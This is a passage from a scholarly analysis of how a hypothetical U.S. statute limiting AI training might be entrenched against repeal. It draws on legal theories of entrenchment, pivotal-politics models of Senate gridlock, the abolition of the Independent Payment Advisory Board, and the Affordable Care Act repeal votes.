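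Posner and Vermeule favor entrenchment mainly because it would let the government make promises people could believe. Lenders might accept lower interest if only a supermajority could repudiate the debt. Members of Congress might all agree that some military bases must close, but each expect to fight to keep the one at home. They would do better to bind themselves in advance to an independent commission's list, and Congress has used a weak form of this arrangement.

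Entrenchment could sometimes burden later majorities less than other ways of committing them. Posner and Vermeule imagine a Congress that wants to convince foreign adversaries that the country will stay well armed. It could station troops abroad, knowing that a later government would find it costly to bring them home, or it could pass a large military budget that only a two-thirds vote could cut. The later government might prefer the budget.

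This argument would apply to the example statute. A foreign government deciding whether to restrain its own AI developers would want to know whether the American limit was likely to survive the next election. So would a company choosing between a larger data centre and research on making smaller models safer. An ordinary statute gives them some assurance, but they might reasonably want more.

Roberts and Chemerinsky answer that entrenchment is dangerous because it would prolong the work of "temporary radical majorities" and make the law slower to respond when conditions or public opinion change. Posner and Vermeule reply that a reckless majority can already do enormous harm. It could give the treasury to a foreign country or abolish the military, and nobody proposes removing the powers that would let it do so.

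That answer is weaker for laws whose harm takes years to appear. Voters would quickly notice if Congress abolished the military, and they could punish the members responsible. A permanent ban on tax increases might be popular for years, with most of the damage falling on people who were too young to vote when it passed. Sterk raises this concern about fairness between generations and adds that special interests would exploit the power to entrench. Posner and Vermeule argue that lobbyists who paid more for an entrenched favour would spend less defending it afterwards. They may be right about total lobbying spending, but the public would still have to live with the favour for longer.

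The need for flexibility also varies by policy area. Doran's examples are government debt, where a firm promise lowers the cost of borrowing, and national security, where policy has to change with circumstances. A limit on AI training resembles both, because other countries and companies would value a firm promise, but the threshold may need frequent changes.

Gilbert (2019), in *The Law and Economics of Entrenchment*, finds that the case for entrenchment also depends on how much effort it takes to change a law. If larger changes take more effort, the case is stronger than scholars had realised. But if much of the effort is the same for any change, an outdated law needs a major change to make that effort worthwhile, and entrenchment encourages only minor ones. That would be a problem for the example statute if computation turned out to be the wrong measure, because a small adjustment to the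 threshold would not help.

Sterk's point about enforcement is the most serious objection. Posner and Vermeule take no position on whether judges should refuse to apply a later law that violates an entrenched one, but say the later Congress would be legally bound either way, since a law can bind officials even if no court enforces it. They may be right. But their best argument for entrenchment is that outsiders could rely on it, and a lender has little reason to accept lower interest because of a promise that only the borrower enforces. Legislators do sometimes keep rules that no court would make them keep, but a foreign government considering major concessions in a bargain over AI would be unwise to count on it.

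### Symmetric entrenchment

Rappaport and McGinnis take a middle position on when entrenchment would be desirable, although they believe the Constitution forbids it in any form. Under what they call symmetric entrenchment, a law may require a supermajority to repeal only if it needed the same supermajority to pass. They treat this as a strong presumption, not an absolute rule. They reason that the higher threshold should produce better laws, because sponsors have to win over people who would otherwise vote no, and that this improvement makes up for the added danger of being stuck with a law.

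Suppose the example statute includes a clause requiring 67 senators to vote for repeal, and the Senate passes the statute by 51 votes to 49. The statute fails the test because a bare majority has imposed a restriction that 66 senators cannot remove. The original supporters could lose 17 of their 51 votes and still block repeal with 34.

Now suppose the statute needed 67 votes to pass and got exactly that many. The protection is symmetric, because any 34 senators could have blocked the statute and any 34 can block its repeal. The table shows how many of the original supporters would have to change their minds, or lose their seats to opponents, for a repeal to pass the Senate.

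| Votes needed for repeal | Statute passed 51 to 49 | Statute passed 67 to 33 |
|---|---|---|
| 51 | 2 | 18 |
| 60 | 11 | 27 |
| 67 | 18 | 34 |

A statute that passed with 67 Senate votes and can be repealed with 51 is open to repeal once 18 of its supporters change sides. The same is true of a statute that passed with 51 votes and has an entrenching clause requiring 67 for repeal. By this measure, winning over 16 more senators at the start protects a statute as much as the clause does, and no court has to uphold that protection. The count is crude, since senators tend to change sides with their party rather than one at a time, but it suggests that someone drafting the statute should focus on winning more votes rather than on entrenchment.

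A symmetric rule, requiring 67 votes to enact the limit as well as to repeal it, would be fair to opponents. But if supporters could count on only 60 votes, enough to end debate under the Senate's present rules, they could not pass the statute. They would also have to decide whether the 67-vote requirement applied to amendments. If it did, 34 senators could block an update to an obsolete threshold, and companies that benefited from the old number would need to persuade only 34 senators to keep it.

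The Senate's 60-vote threshold for cloture is already a milder kind of symmetry, and it does not depend on winning the constitutional argument.

### The Independent Payment Advisory Board

The clearest modern test of these ideas was the Independent Payment Advisory Board, which the Affordable Care Act of 2010 created to slow spending on Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for people over 65. The board's supporters hoped that experts serving six-year terms would make cuts that elected politicians avoided, the kind of bargain within government that Posner and Vermeule had in mind.

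The Congressional Research Service's *The Independent Payment Advisory Board (IPAB)* (2017) explains how the board was meant to work. Each year, Medicare's chief actuary would compare projected growth in spending per patient with a target. If growth exceeded the target, the board's fifteen voting members would have to propose savings, and the health secretary would have to carry them out unless Congress found equal savings elsewhere or ended the process. The board could not ration care, restrict benefits or raise premiums, so it would have had to rely largely on paying doctors and other providers less. Before the act passed, the Congressional Budget Office expected the board to save $15.5 billion over five years, about 0.4% of Medicare spending.

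The act also barred both chambers from considering any bill that would undo the board's cuts without matching the savings. The Senate could waive this ban only by a three-fifths vote.

The act let Congress end the process through a joint resolution, which becomes law in the same way as a bill. Under the terms in the U.S. Code (2011), a member had to introduce the resolution between 1 January and 1 February 2017. It could have no preamble, and the act dictated its title and its only sentence. If the Senate committee did not release it within 20 days, 30 senators could bring it out by petition, after which the Senate could debate it for at most ten hours and could not amend it. Three-fifths of the members of each chamber had to vote for it, or 60 senators and 261 representatives if every seat was full. It then had to become law by 15 August 2017, and the board would close a year later.

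For cuts taking effect in 2020 or later, the act let Congress substitute its own law for the board's proposal only if it had passed the substitute *and* had enacted the 2017 resolution. Under a literal reading, Congress would generally lose the power to override the board if it missed the deadline for the resolution. The Congressional Research Service described the two conditions as alternatives, which makes more sense but is hard to reconcile with the word "and."

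Even so, the act did not forbid Congress to abolish the board by an ordinary bill. It also recognised "the constitutional right of either House to change the rules" on procedure, including the three-fifths vote on the resolution but not the deadlines. The House used that right at the start of new Congresses in 2013, 2015 and 2017. Without needing the agreement of the Senate or the President, it adopted rules under which the act's restrictions on how it handled the board's proposals did not apply.

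Meanwhile, opponents had gone to court. Eric Novack, an orthopaedic surgeon in Arizona whose practice got 12.5% of its patient-care payments from Medicare, argued that Congress had unlawfully handed its legislative power to the board. In *Coons v. Lew* (2014), the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ordered this claim dismissed because it came too early. The board could not recommend lower payments to providers like Novack until 2019 and might never do so, so the court found that the harm he feared was "wholly contingent upon the occurrence of unforeseeable events." The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in March 2015.

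The court therefore did not rule on delegation, and entrenchment was not part of the appeal. Two members of the House, Jeff Flake and Trent Franks, had joined the suit and claimed that parts of the act violated their First Amendment rights. As legislators, they had the most direct complaint about limits on what Congress could do. But the plaintiffs dropped that claim after a Supreme Court decision in another case, and neither congressman appealed.

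The board never had any members. The Congressional Research Service attributes this to Medicare spending growing too slowly to trigger any cuts. In 2016 the actuary expected growth to exceed the target the following year, but the 2017 calculation put the date at 2021. An empty board would not have prevented cuts, because the act made the health secretary responsible for them if the board failed to act.

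In 2017 members of both parties introduced three resolutions in the prescribed words, but Congress enacted none by the August deadline. In November the House voted 307 to 111 for an ordinary bill to abolish the board, and Congress then put the repeal into the Bipartisan Budget Act of 2018, which also relaxed the spending caps for two years. The Social Security Administration's *Independent Medicare Advisory Board* gives the repeal's effective date as 9 February 2018. The repeal took effect even though the House had passed the act by 240 votes to 186, which was 21 votes short of the three-fifths that the special resolution would have needed.

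Congress abolished the board through ordinary legislation less than six months after missing its supposed last chance to do so, which is good evidence that a special repeal procedure with a deadline does not prevent ordinary repeal. But the board was an easy target because it had no members, had made no cuts and had opponents in both parties. It had nothing like the support that protects Social Security, the public pension programme, which Levinson and Sachs, in *Political Entrenchment and Public Law* (2015), use as an example of a law that lasts without any legal barrier to its repeal. An AI licensing office with active defenders might be much harder to abolish, but its defenders would be the reason, not a clause like the board's.

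A court could also have upheld the ordinary repeal without deciding whether one Congress may impose a three-fifths requirement on another, because that requirement applied only to the special resolution. State courts have faced the question more directly. The Institute for Justice's *State Con Law Case of the Week* describes a South Carolina decision that struck down a statute's two-thirds voting requirement because, unless the state constitution provides otherwise, the legislature "shall legislate by majority vote."

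## The view that Senate procedure makes statutes last

Supporters of a federal limit on AI can't write a clause that prevents its repeal, but they may not need one, because on one influential view de facto entrenchment already protects most statutes. The strength of this protection depends on how many votes a repeal needs, so it can be estimated.

### The pivotal politics model

The best-known estimate comes from the political scientist Keith Krehbiel. In *Pivotal Politics* (1998), he argued that the decisive vote on a bill is usually the one that ends a filibuster or overrides a veto, rather than the one that gives the bill a simple majority. The legislator who casts that decisive vote is called a pivot.

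The model puts every possible policy on a single line. For AI, the line might run from 0 (no limit on training) to 100 (a ban on training any large model). Each legislator has a favourite point and prefers policies closer to it. A senator whose favourite is 40 would choose a limit at 50 over one at 20. The existing law is also a point on the line, and it stays in force unless Congress replaces it.

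Magazinnik (2020), in *Introduction to the American Political Process*, a lecture course at MIT, sets out the order of moves in the model. The median legislator, who has as many colleagues on one side as on the other, proposes a bill or leaves the law alone. The filibuster pivot, whose vote completes the 60 needed for cloture, decides whether the bill can go forward. The President then signs or vetoes it. After a veto, the veto pivot, whose vote completes the two-thirds needed to override, decides whether the bill becomes law. The model assumes that everyone knows what everyone else wants, so nobody gains by proposing a bill that is sure to fail.

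The gridlock interval is the range of existing policies that no proposal can change. If the law lies inside this interval, any change would make at least one pivot worse off, and that pivot would block the change.

### The gridlock interval in numbers

Suppose the 100 senators are numbered by how strictly they want to limit AI training, from senator 1, who wants the strictest limit, to senator 100, who wants the loosest. Loosening the law takes 60 votes from the loose end, so it needs senator 41's vote. Tightening it takes 60 votes from the strict end, so it needs senator 60's vote. A law that falls between what those two senators want can't be loosened or tightened.

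A veto extends the interval on the President's side. Brady and Volden calculated the resulting ranges in *Revolving Gridlock*, which builds on Krehbiel's work. The table applies them to AI and adds the ranges for a Senate in which a simple majority could end debate.

| The President | Interval if cloture needs 60 votes | Interval if a simple majority is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Would sign any bill that passes | Senators 41 to 60 | Senators 50 to 51 |
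| Wants looser limits | Senators 41 to 67 | Senators 50 to 67 |
| Wants stricter limits | Senators 34 to 60 | Senators 34 to 51 |

Suppose the example statute sets exactly the limit that senator 45 wants, and 55 senators want a looser one. If the President agrees with them, only the filibuster keeps them from loosening the statute. If the President wants strict limits, the 55 senators need 12 more votes to override a veto, so the number of votes needed to end debate makes no difference.

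So the 60-vote threshold protects a limit on AI mainly when the President opposes the limit. The statute is in most danger when the President, the House and 51 to 59 senators all want to repeal it, and the threshold is then the only formal obstacle.

These figures leave out the Vice President's tie-breaking vote and assume that the President is more extreme than the veto pivot. If the President is more moderate, the interval ends at the President's preferred policy, so a very centrist President hardly widens it. The House has no filibuster, so its interval runs only from its median member to its veto pivot. Since both chambers must agree, the more restrictive chamber sets the limit in each direction.

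### How a stuck policy comes loose

Brady and Volden illustrate the model with the minimum wage. In 1977 Congress voted to raise it in steps from $2.30 to $3.35 an hour. After Ronald Reagan became President in 1981, liberal senators had enough votes to filibuster a cut, but not enough to override the veto an increase would have met. The wage stayed at $3.35 throughout Reagan's two terms, while inflation reduced its purchasing power by about a quarter. In September 1988, 53 senators voted to end a filibuster against an increase, seven fewer than the 60 needed.

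By 1989 the minimum wage had fallen so far in real terms that even fairly conservative members wanted to raise it. Brady and Volden put the veto pivot's preferred wage at $4.00. That legislator would have accepted anything up to $4.65, which was as far above $4.00 as the existing wage of $3.35 was below it. Congress passed an increase to $4.55. President George H. W. Bush, who had offered $4.25, vetoed it, and the House failed to override the veto. Later that year Congress accepted $4.25.

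The result fell within the predicted range, but the range was wide, and Brady and Volden were explaining an outcome they already knew. Krehbiel's own version assumes that Congress gets one attempt and doesn't bargain further after a veto, and it would have predicted about $4.65.

The wage's decline was a case of policy drift, and the model roughly shows how far drift must go before Congress acts. Suppose the example statute starts at 50 on the AI line and drifts towards 0. If senator 60's favourite point is 40, the Senate will not tighten the limit until it has drifted below 40. If the President opposes strict limits and senator 67's favourite point is 25, the limit must drift below 25 before Congress will tighten it.

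When a policy outside the interval changes, the change is often large, which Magazinnik lists among the model's main lessons. Suppose Congress had set the limit at 90 during a panic about AI, and senator 41 came to prefer 40. Senator 41 would then vote even for complete repeal, because 0 is closer to 40 than 90 is. A very strict law could therefore be easier to repeal completely than a moderate one.

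Elections can also open a policy to change by moving the pivots. A new President can move them by shifting the threat of a veto to the other side. When Bill Clinton succeeded Bush in 1993, Congress could change policies that Bush's vetoes had protected. But Republican senators could still filibuster, and they stopped Clinton's jobs stimulus package although Democrats controlled both chambers. Krehbiel argued in *Institutional and Partisan Sources of Gridlock* (1996) that supermajority rules produce gridlock whether or not one party controls the whole government.

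### Veto players

Krehbiel designed his model for American institutions, while the political scientist George Tsebelis wanted a theory that could compare any two countries. His *Veto Players* (2002) defines a veto player as a person or body that must agree before the law can change. The United States has three: the House, the Senate and the President. Policy is more stable when there are more veto players, when their views are further apart, and when each is more united internally.

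By this count, Britain has a single veto player, the governing party. A British government with a reliable majority could therefore repeal a limit on AI training soon after it changed its mind. Coalitions usually govern Italy, so it has several veto players. Tsebelis therefore expects Italian laws to be about as hard to change as American ones, despite the two countries' different constitutions.

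An extra veto player does not make a law harder to change if its views lie between those of the other veto players, as Tsebelis (2000) shows in *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis*. If the House wants a limit between what the Senate and the President want, it will accept any change that suits them both. By the same logic, the drafters of the example statute would gain little by requiring a safety board to approve every change in the computation threshold, unless the board was likely to be more protective than everyone else with a veto.

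Tsebelis also treats the filibuster as a supermajority rule, and uses it to explain David Mayhew's 1991 finding that Congress passed about as many important laws when the parties shared control of the government as when one party held all of it. If party conflict causes gridlock, shared control should have produced fewer. But the minority party has nearly always had enough senators to sustain a filibuster, so important bills have needed support from both parties even under one-party control. Mayhew's finding fits Krehbiel's model for the same reason.

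### Who decides what reaches a vote

The calculations so far assume that a repeal with enough support will get a vote. In the House, the majority party's leaders and committee chairs decide whether it does. Cox and McCubbins argue in *Setting the Agenda* (2005) that this control over the agenda is the majority party's main source of power. Its leaders may struggle to make members vote against their own opinions or those of their constituents, but they can keep a bill off the floor much more easily. Members can try to force a vote, though Cox and McCubbins think such attempts usually fail because they take too much effort.

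They say the party expects its leaders, at a minimum, not to push a bill that would pass against the wishes of most of the party. In the House that meets in January 2027, where NBC News expects 259 Democrats, 130 would be a majority of the party. If those 130 opposed repealing an AI statute, the leaders might refuse to hold a vote even if the other 129 Democrats and all 176 Republicans, 305 members in total, supported repeal. That is an extreme case, and leaders would be under heavy pressure to give way, but it shows that agenda control can let less than a third of the House block a repeal.

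Suppose that, on the AI line, the median House member wants a limit at 50 and the median member of the majority party wants one at 70. If the law came to a vote, the House would move it to 50. The party's median member would rather keep any existing limit between 50 and 90, because it is closer to 70 than 50 is, so the party's leaders have reason to block votes on limits in that range. This protection ends when the party loses its majority, and the new leaders may be eager to schedule a repeal vote.

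Cox and McCubbins made this argument against Krehbiel, who had claimed that the two parties' efforts to influence votes were either negligible or cancelled each other out. They replied that a party that controls which bills come up can shape the law without changing any member's vote on a bill.

Much of the evidence concerns how often a party is "rolled", meaning that a bill passes although most of the party's members voted against it. The House majority party is rarely rolled, which Cox and McCubbins took as a sign that its leaders keep such bills off the floor. Krehbiel (2007), in *Partisan Roll Rates in a Nonpartisan Legislature*, modelled a House in which members voted their own preferences and parties had no influence. The results were consistent with real House data, so he concluded that roll rates exaggerate the majority party's power. Patterson and Schwartz (2020), in *Parties, agendas,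 and roll rates*, likewise found that the low rates were about what chance alone would produce.

To roll a party with 259 seats, a bill would have to pass with no more than 129 of that party's votes, so it would need at least 89 from the other side. Few bills would attract that combination even if the leaders did nothing, so the low roll rate is poor evidence for agenda control. But these studies do not show that leaders lack the power to withhold a vote, and it remains uncertain how many of the bills they withhold would have passed.

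The two explanations are compatible. Birkhead and Ragusa (2015), in *Parties, Preferences, and Congressional Organization*, found that shifts in the gridlock interval and the majority party's control of the agenda both affected how often Congress repealed major laws.

### How many senators would have to change

Suppose the example statute passes the Senate by 60 votes to 40. Its opponents need 60 votes to get a repeal past a filibuster, so 20 supporters would have to change their minds or lose their seats to opponents. If the Senate lowered the threshold to a simple majority, 11 changes would be enough. Repealing a statute that passed by 51 votes to 49 under simple-majority rules would take only two.

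The threshold protects the statute in two ways. The bill needs nine more supporters to pass, which raises the number of changes needed for repeal from two to 11. Repeal also needs nine more votes, which raises the number to 20. If a later Senate abolished the threshold, the statute would lose the second protection but keep the first. A President who supported the statute could raise the number to 27 by vetoing the repeal.

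The 2026 midterm elections give an idea of how large these numbers are. Republicans held 53 seats going into them, and Democrats will have 56 in January, a net gain of nine. Greene describes the Democratic victories as sweeping. A swing that size would still leave opponents of a statute passed with 60 votes two short of a simple majority for repeal and 11 short of cloture. In a Senate without the 60-vote threshold, it would give opponents of a statute passed with 51 votes more than enough votes to repeal it.

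But counting seats is only a rough guide. It works best when the vote on the statute split along party lines. If both parties had supported the limit, a Republican who replaced a Democrat might support it too, so a large swing between the parties could produce few votes for repeal.

Opponents may also settle for weakening the statute, which requires fewer senators to switch sides. Suppose the limit is exactly where the middle of the Senate wants it. About 50 senators would then prefer a slightly looser one, including ten who voted for the statute because they thought it better than no limit. A bill to loosen it slightly would need ten more votes to reach cloture, half as many as full repeal. If a simple majority were enough, it would need one more. Supporters who count only the votes for repeal may therefore overestimate how safe the limit itself is.

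### Where the model simplifies

Krehbiel called his theory "unabashedly elementary." It has to leave out much of politics to produce such definite numbers, and some of the omissions matter for AI.

Placing senators on a single line is an obvious simplification. A senator might want strict rules for training large models but also want to stop states from regulating AI. Another might care more about a military base at home than about either issue. Such senators can trade votes, so a repeal that would fail alone might pass as part of a larger bargain. Brady and Volden acknowledge that leaders can win over a pivot with local spending instead of changes to the bill, though they add that the large deficits of the 1980s left less money for this.

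Supermajority rules may matter more when a body decides several issues together. Tsebelis shows that under simple majority rule, there is then nearly always some change that a majority would prefer to the present law. If the body needs a supermajority, there may be no change with enough support to pass. Dropping the assumption that policies lie on a single line therefore makes the numbers less exact, but there is still reason to think that a 60-vote threshold stabilises the law.

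The model also treats preferences as fixed and the effects of a bill as known, but legislators often misjudge what a law will do or how voters will react. In 1988 Congress expanded Medicare to cover the costs of catastrophic illness. It repealed most of the law the next year, after many older people objected to paying for the new benefits. In Brady and Volden's interpretation, such laws turned out to lie outside the gridlock interval, so Congress could change them quickly. That is reasonable, but it makes the theory harder to test, because one can say the same of any law after its repeal.

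A limit on AI training would be especially vulnerable to surprises. Nobody knows how much a licence requirement would slow useful research, or whether a serious accident would make it more popular. Learning either could change many senators' positions at once, and the calculation based on the original vote would then be of little use.

Party pressure is the other large omission. Brady and Volden considered what would happen if each party voted as a united bloc for its own ideal policy. As long as both had at least 41 senators, the gridlock interval would stretch from one party's ideal to the other's, and nearly every law between them would be safe. Strong parties would usually make statutes last longer. They could also shorten a statute's life by pressing reluctant moderates to support a repeal, but even a united majority would need 60 seats to end a filibuster without votes from the other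 party.

Brady and Volden assumed weaker parties because members often voted with the other party in the period they studied. When the House sustained Bush's veto of the minimum wage bill, 20 Republicans voted against him and 28 Democrats voted with him. Polarisation, the growing distance between the parties, has made such votes less common. *Pivotal politics, partisan polarization, and policy predictability* (2018) argues that Krehbiel's framework is still useful for studying the effects of polarisation, because models based only on the median voter cannot explain gridlock or drift.

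These claims are hard to test rigorously. Researchers cannot directly observe where an existing law lies on the line or what each senator privately wants, so they have to estimate both. *Causal Inference from Pivotal Politics Theories* adds that there is almost nothing like a natural experiment to study, because the things that move the pivots, such as elections, also change much else. Supermajority rules very plausibly make laws harder to change in general, but the exact number of votes that would save a particular statute is much less certain.

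### The same votes block a new limit

The Senate rules that protect a statute restraining AI also make such a statute hard to pass. If Congress has not yet required a licence to train a large model, 41 senators can block the requirement even if the other 59 and the President want it. The University of Chicago Center for Effective Government notes that many popular bills with majority support fail because their sponsors can't overcome a potential filibuster.

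Senate procedure would give a weak limit the same protection. Suppose the sponsors could win 60 votes only by setting the computation threshold so high that no company would reach it for several years. They might plan to lower it later, but they would need 60 votes again, and some of the senators who accepted the high threshold may have done so because they opposed a lower one.

Tsebelis does not call stability good or bad in itself, because whether people have reason to want it depends on whether they like the existing law. In his example, a system with many veto players tends to preserve high government deficits in Italy, where they are customary, and low ones in Switzerland. Equitable Growth's *The effects of the filibuster on U.S. economic policymaking* argues similarly that when inequality is already high, a rule that favours existing policy makes it harder for the government to narrow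 the gap between rich and poor.

The 60-vote threshold is an obstacle for supporters of a statutory limit on AI until the statute passes. After that, it helps keep the limit in force, though it also makes the limit harder to tighten. Supporters could abolish the threshold to pass the statute with 51 votes, but a later majority could then repeal the statute with 51 votes too.

The threshold also protects some laws less than others. The policy writer Mike Konczal points out that Democrats needed 60 votes to pass the Affordable Care Act, while Republicans needed only 50 for their attempts to repeal much of it, because they used reconciliation. Laws that work through taxes and spending are more exposed to repeal through reconciliation than a bare prohibition would be.

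The 60-vote threshold could even endanger the example statute's licensing office, which depends on yearly funding, because annual spending bills normally need 60 votes to end debate. *A Question for the Filibuster* explains that during the 2025 government shutdown, Senate Republicans had 53 seats and needed seven Democrats to pass a temporary funding bill. Opponents of AI licensing could use the same leverage to demand cuts to the office, although they would have to hold up money for other agencies to do it.

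## The view that organised support, more than procedure, makes statutes last

A high threshold for repeal protects a law only if enough legislators want to keep it. Krehbiel's model takes their preferences as given. Other scholars have asked where those preferences come from. One influential answer is that a law can create supporters who press legislators to defend it.

Levinson and Sachs apply this idea to entrenchment. They argue that politicians who can't legally forbid repeal can get much the same result by passing laws that shift political power towards the people who want those laws to last. They call this functional entrenchment. It is a form of de facto entrenchment that comes from what the law does rather than from the procedure for repealing it.

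### How a law creates its own defenders

Their main example is Social Security. Before Congress created the programme in 1935, older Americans were not especially active or powerful in politics. The pensions gave them a benefit to defend, and the money and organisation to defend it. President Franklin Roosevelt intended this, and boasted that "no damn politician" could ever scrap the programme.

A party can also use ordinary laws to weaken its opponents. In 2011 Wisconsin's Republican legislature sharply limited collective bargaining by public employees, whose unions mostly supported Democrats, but exempted the unions that had endorsed the Republican governor. Other laws change the local electorate. When a city restricts smoking, some smokers quit and others move away, which leaves fewer voters who want to lift the restrictions. Legislators can also hand decisions to a body they expect to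 stay sympathetic.

Levinson and Sachs imagine a coalition that wants to protect a climate law from the next majority. It could create tradeable pollution permits, so that companies holding them would have a stake in the system. It could drive polluting industries abroad, where they would have less influence on American politics. Or it could give broad powers to the Environmental Protection Agency.

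Tradeable permits might work for AI. Suppose the example statute capped the total computation companies could use for training and let them buy and sell shares of it. A company that had paid for a large share would lose money if Congress lifted the cap, so it would have a reason to oppose repeal. The other two methods are less promising. Driving AI developers abroad would defeat the purpose if they trained the same models there, and a licensing office's support for the statute would depend on the director the President chose.

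Courts condemn an unrepealable statute but tolerate a law designed to cripple the other party's donors. Levinson and Sachs consider whether this is because formal entrenchment does more harm or is easier to identify, and they find neither explanation fully persuasive. There is still a practical difference, because a clause requiring two-thirds for repeal would bind a later majority even if everyone who once benefited from the law had lost interest, whereas functional entrenchment weakens as its supporters fall away.

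The political scientist Paul Pierson studies policy feedback, which is how a policy affects later political decisions about it. As Levinson and Sachs summarise his *Politics in Time* (2004), he compares policies with technologies such as the QWERTY keyboard, which became harder to replace as more people learned to use it. A policy can also become hard to replace if it is expensive to set up and people make plans around it. Workers who expect a state pension, for instance, may save less on their own, and would then suffer badly if Congress abolished it.

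Only some of the investments that companies make in response to a statute give them a reason to defend it. An AI developer that has hired fifty people to handle licence applications may have a reason to lobby for repeal, because it could then dismiss them and save their salaries. A company that sells safety tests to licence applicants has a reason to lobby against repeal, because it would lose its customers.

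### Reforms and superstatutes

In *Reforms at Risk* (2008), the political scientist Eric Patashnik followed several large reforms after Congress had passed them. The 1978 law that ended federal control of air fares and routes survived. It exposed the airlines to competition, which made the industry less united and less able to press for a return to the old rules. The Tax Reform Act of 1986 removed many tax breaks in return for lower rates, but Congress soon began to raise the rates and add new breaks. The interests that wanted tax breaks were still there, and nobody organised to keep the tax code simple.

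William Eskridge and John Ferejohn are more hopeful about laws with broad public purposes. In *A Republic of Statutes* (2010), they describe superstatutes, a few laws, such as the Civil Rights Act of 1964, that have become almost as secure as parts of the Constitution. On their account, a superstatute grows out of a successful social movement and passes after long debate among several institutions. Administrators then find practical ways to apply it and win it more supporters, until the parties no longer dispute its principles.

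*Superstatutory Entrenchment* (2011), an essay in the Yale Law Journal's online forum, doubts that debate has this effect. It argues that discussion produces real agreement only in unusual conditions, such as when everyone states their wishes honestly, listens to the others and keeps going until they agree, whereas members of Congress bargain. Its example is the National Environmental Policy Act, which makes federal agencies study the environmental effects of their plans but does not require any particular level of protection. The essay argues that environmental laws of that era lasted largely because they were moderate and agencies applied them flexibly, while the partisan argument about them never stopped.

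The essay also criticises Eskridge and Ferejohn for using "entrenchment" to mean a fact about certain laws, a political process and something to approve of. This makes their theory hard to test, since it is easy to call a law a superstatute once it has survived. Such a law may still be secure only against Congress. In 2013 the Supreme Court disabled a central part of the Voting Rights Act, another of their examples.

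Flexibility can also weaken a statute, and *Superstatutory Entrenchment* finds no clear line between adapting a law and undoing it. If Congress let the AI licensing office adjust the computation threshold, the office might raise it every year to keep companies content. The statute would then face little opposition, but it would also restrain very little.

Formal protection did not save Prohibition once public support collapsed. Mayhew and Yan (2025), in *Intensity, Geography, and Time*, count the campaign against it among three major drives since 1900 to repeal domestic measures passed by Congress. The ban on alcohol was part of the Constitution, so removing it required another amendment. Thirty-two states had already banned alcohol when the national ban took effect. But opponents had warned in Congress that the government could not enforce it. Support for repeal grew through the 1920s and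 then soared, and the amendment was repealed after 14 years.

### The attempt to repeal the Affordable Care Act

The Affordable Care Act survived a repeal attempt in 2017 with much less procedural protection. Republicans held the presidency, the House and 52 Senate seats, and they used reconciliation, so they needed only 50 senators and the Vice President's tie-breaking vote. They had promised repeal in two party platforms. *Congress in Reverse* (Ragusa and Birkhead 2020) notes more than fifty symbolic votes against the law in the previous six years.

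The act paid states to extend Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, to adults with incomes somewhat above the poverty line. By 2017, 31 states and the District of Columbia had accepted the money. The expansion covered more than ten million adults, and the federal government paid 95% of the cost for those newly eligible. The act also charged a penalty to most people who went without insurance, to bring healthy people into the market and hold down premiums.

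In May 2017 the House passed a repeal bill by 217 votes to 213. The Congressional Budget Office estimated that it would reduce Medicaid spending by $834 billion over ten years and leave 23 million more people uninsured by 2026. Hospitals, doctors and AARP, the main lobby for older Americans, campaigned against it. Several Republican governors whose states had expanded Medicaid also objected, including John Kasich of Ohio and Brian Sandoval of Nevada.

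The Senate then voted on several versions in one week.

| July 2017 | Proposal | Vote | Republicans against |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 July | Begin debate | 51–50, with the Vice President breaking a tie | 2 |
| 25 July | Replace much of the act and cut Medicaid | 43–57 | 9 |
| 26 July | Repeal much of the act, with a two-year delay for the main parts | 45–55 | 7 |
| 28 July | End or suspend the insurance penalties but leave Medicaid alone | 49–51 | 3 |

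The replacement plan needed 60 votes because parts of it did not meet the budget rules, but it received only 43, so it would have failed under a simple majority too. The filibuster therefore did not save the core of the law, although reconciliation rules did limit what Republicans could put in their bills.

The vote on 26 July is the strongest evidence that beneficiaries matter. The Senate had passed a very similar bill in 2015, when everyone knew that President Obama would veto it. Six of the seven Republicans who voted against repeal in 2017 had voted for it then. In 2017, unlike in 2015, a vote for repeal could take insurance away from their constituents. Five of the seven came from states that had expanded Medicaid, but many other Republicans from such states voted for repeal, including the other senators from Arizona and Alaska, so the expansion can't be the whole explanation.

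Medicaid explains the final vote less well, since that bill left the expansion unchanged. John McCain joined fellow Republicans Susan Collins and Lisa Murkowski in defeating it. McCain objected that Republican leaders had bypassed the committees and Democrats, and some senators feared that negotiations with the House would restore the Medicaid cuts. Ragusa and Birkhead find that Congress is most likely to repeal laws when a united party wins control after a long time in the minority, but Republicans were not united on health care.

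The law had also become more popular. Mayhew and Yan report that, just after it passed, majorities in 35 states viewed it unfavourably in surveys by Kaiser, a health research foundation. By the summer of 2017, about half the country viewed it favourably. Under Levinson and Sachs's definition, a law that survives because most people like it, such as the law against murder, isn't entrenched. But popularity is just as useful as entrenchment to someone who only wants a statute to last.

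The only major part of the Affordable Care Act that Congress undid in 2017 was the penalty for lacking insurance, which for an adult was $695 or 2.5% of income, whichever was higher. In December a tax law cut the penalty to zero from 2019, and Collins and Murkowski both voted for it. The Congressional Budget Office expected the change to save $338 billion over ten years because fewer people would sign up for subsidised insurance, and the savings helped to pay for the tax cuts. The people who paid the penalty knew what it cost them. Its benefit, somewhat lower premiums, was spread across everyone who bought their own insurance, and few of them would have attributed the lower premiums to the penalty.

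Organised support does not always protect a statute from cuts. By 2024, according to Mayhew and Yan, all but ten states had joined the Medicaid expansion. In 2025 Republicans nevertheless used reconciliation to cut Medicaid and impose work requirements on adults the expansion had covered, though they left the expansion itself in place. The same law cut clean-energy tax credits, even though those credits supported jobs in Republican districts.

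### Who would defend a limit on AI training

The example statute looks more like the insurance penalty than like Medicaid. Its costs would fall on a few very rich companies, which could calculate how much money they had lost when a licence was refused. Everyone would benefit from a lower risk of disaster, but nobody could identify a particular disaster that the statute had prevented. The economist Mancur Olson argued in 1965 that small groups with a lot at stake organise more easily than large groups whose members each have little at stake.

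Laws can last despite that imbalance, as many pollution laws with the same pattern of costs and benefits have for half a century. But those laws had the support of environmental organisations with large memberships, and they often let private citizens sue to enforce them. A limit on AI would also need groups willing to defend it.

Auditors could be one source of organised support. If the statute required an outside audit before each licence, some firms would depend on that work for their income. There would be few of them at first, and their customers would be the companies they audited, so they might care more about keeping the audits than about keeping the limit strict.

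The licensed companies might want to keep the statute if it shut out new competitors. But a limit low enough to matter would restrain them too, and they would be the first to want larger training runs. They might well defend the licence requirement while lobbying to make licences easier to get.

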